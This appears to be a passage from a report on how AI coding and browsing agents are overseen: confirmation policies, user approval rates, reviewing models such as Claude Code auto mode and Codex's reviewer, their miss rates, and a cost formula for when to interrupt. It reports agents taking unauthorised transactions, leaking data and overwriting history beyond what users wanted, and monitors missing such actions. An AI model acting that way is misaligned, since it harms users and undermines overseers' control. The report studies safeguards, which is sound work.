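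In a later round with more experienced participants, individuals working unaided were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, raising accuracy to 90.3%. But the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. Some of the participants behind the 91.3% figure had also taken part before, so practice may explain part of that result. A developer therefore needs to retest what it shows its raters as the raters improve.

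### Asking before listed kinds of action

Some agents ask the user before taking certain listed actions. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to ask before actions with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked every time before making a payment or changing who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. It also pauses if the user stops watching while it uses a sensitive site, such as a bank's.

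OpenAI first trained this policy into the model. It later moved the policy into written instructions, which it can update quickly and outside developers can adapt, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored 100% on confirmations for payments and high-stakes messages and 94% on confirmations overall. The earlier 91.0% measures only how often the agent asked when it should have, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

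A list of action types resembles outcome-based review because it selects outputs by what the system is about to do, regardless of the model's confidence. Compliance is also easy to check, since a payment on a bank statement with no matching request is a breach. The list has similar weaknesses too, because the system interrupts the user as much for a coffee order as for a flight booking, and a harmful action goes through without review if nobody thought to list it.

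Developers, however, choose the listed actions for their stakes rather than because they are adverse decisions. The user reviewing an action is also often the person who would bear the loss, and so has a better reason to look carefully than a loan officer does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives evidence on whether such a policy prevents harm. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and measured how often they caused outcomes the user had not authorised. The tests were deliberately hard, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

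| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | GPT-6 Astra with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model but little to Astra, which overstepped much less often than the older model even without it. For both models, the policy worked best against unauthorised transactions. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because an agent can disclose data during an ordinary task, which makes disclosures harder to list than payments.

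### How often users approve

Coding agents can ask for approval much more often, because almost any command could do damage. In its manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

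Many users avoid permission requests. Nearly half of those who use Claude Code from the command line have written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Anthropic also found that users grant the agent more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder. OpenAI saw similar behaviour with its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

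Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To test whether users catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

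A model checking the same commands blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the model allowed, so adding their reviews to the model's would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the study probably underestimates how carefully people protect their own files. The study also comes from the company that sells the model.

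Users are much more critical when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of plans. Many of the rejected plans may be poor rather than dangerous. Still, a plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted more easily than they can a single command.

### Letting a model judge the risk

Instead of relying on a fixed list, developers can have a second model judge which actions are too risky to run. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and made it the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check. The second model examines most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged.

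When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, though it may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

Anthropic tested the model on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the careful check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%. Because there were only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

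In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. These are good cases to send to a person because users know what they meant, and studies of lending found that reviewers help most when they have information the model lacks.

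Codex works in a similar way. It can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. OpenAI says this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. In an illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need review. The reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven and stops to ask the user about the other three, compared with 720 interruptions under manual approval.

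The makers of another coding tool, Cursor, report that their model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews.

| Product | Blocked by the reviewing model | Risky actions missed | Interruptions for the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of 52 real cases, 11% of planted commands | When the agent asks, or after repeated blocks |
| Codex | About 1% of requests | 9.7% of invented overeager actions | About 3 per 10,000 actions |
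| Cursor | About 4% of actions reviewed | – | At least one in about 7% of chats |

The miss rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products. They also depend heavily on which cases the testers choose. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

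Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those with riskier projects may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

Judging risk is closer to ranking by expected loss than to uncertainty-based review, because it combines the chance that the user would object with the damage if they did. An agent may be certain that deleting a folder will complete its task, but the reviewing model should still stop it if the user might want the folder. These products also send people fewer of the doubtful cases than a lender with two thresholds would, because the reviewing model decides most of them itself.

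Meta applies a similar idea to finished code. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that automatically reviews code changes according to risk. Changes per developer had risen 51% while reviewers' time stayed flat. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. The accepted changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. But the system accepts only low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents anyway, so the lower rate doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do.

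### When an action can be undone

A request for approval is worthwhile if

c × h × K > r

where h is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, K is the cost if it goes ahead anyway, c is the chance that the user would notice the problem when asked, and r is the cost of the interruption. If the user can undo the action, K falls from the full damage to the cost of noticing and reversing it.

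Suppose an interruption costs $1 and there is a 2% chance that the user would object to what the agent is about to do. If the agent is about to delete customer records that have no backup, and losing them would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $100. Asking a user who notices 17% of bad requests saves $17 on average, so the agent should ask. If the agent is about to overwrite a file that the user can restore for $5, the expected loss is only 10 cents, so it shouldn't ask. Even if the user noticed every bad request, asking would be worthwhile only if the chance of an objection exceeded 20%.

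An agent can therefore take easily reversible actions despite considerable doubt. Anthropic applies this reasoning by letting edits inside a project skip the check, because developers can inspect them later using version control, which stores earlier versions of files. But a mistake can be reversed only if someone notices it. If one bad edit in ten goes unnoticed until it does $200 of damage, K rises from $5 to $24.50. At a 20% chance of an objection, the expected loss is then $4.90, and asking is worthwhile if the user, when asked, would notice at least about a fifth of the bad edits.

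Needless requests may also make users less careful with important ones. If 50 requests about harmless edits reduce the share of bad requests a user notices from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the expected saving on the deletion falls from $17 to $5. It's unclear from the experiment how much of that drop came from the requests themselves rather than tiredness, but either would be a reason to ask about the riskiest actions early, for example in a plan.

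A simple list of action types is a poor guide to reversibility because the same type of action can be easy or impossible to undo. A command that discards unsaved changes to a project is harmless if the project has no unsaved changes, so auto mode checks for them first. It also checks whether code is going to a private or a public repository, because nobody can reliably take back a secret once it is public.

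Developers now combine the two designs. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, however the model assesses the case. OpenAI's always-on agents, dots, have their own policy on when to ask, and the company has adapted Codex's reviewing agent for them. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult cases, that reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised. Anthropic had found the same weakness.
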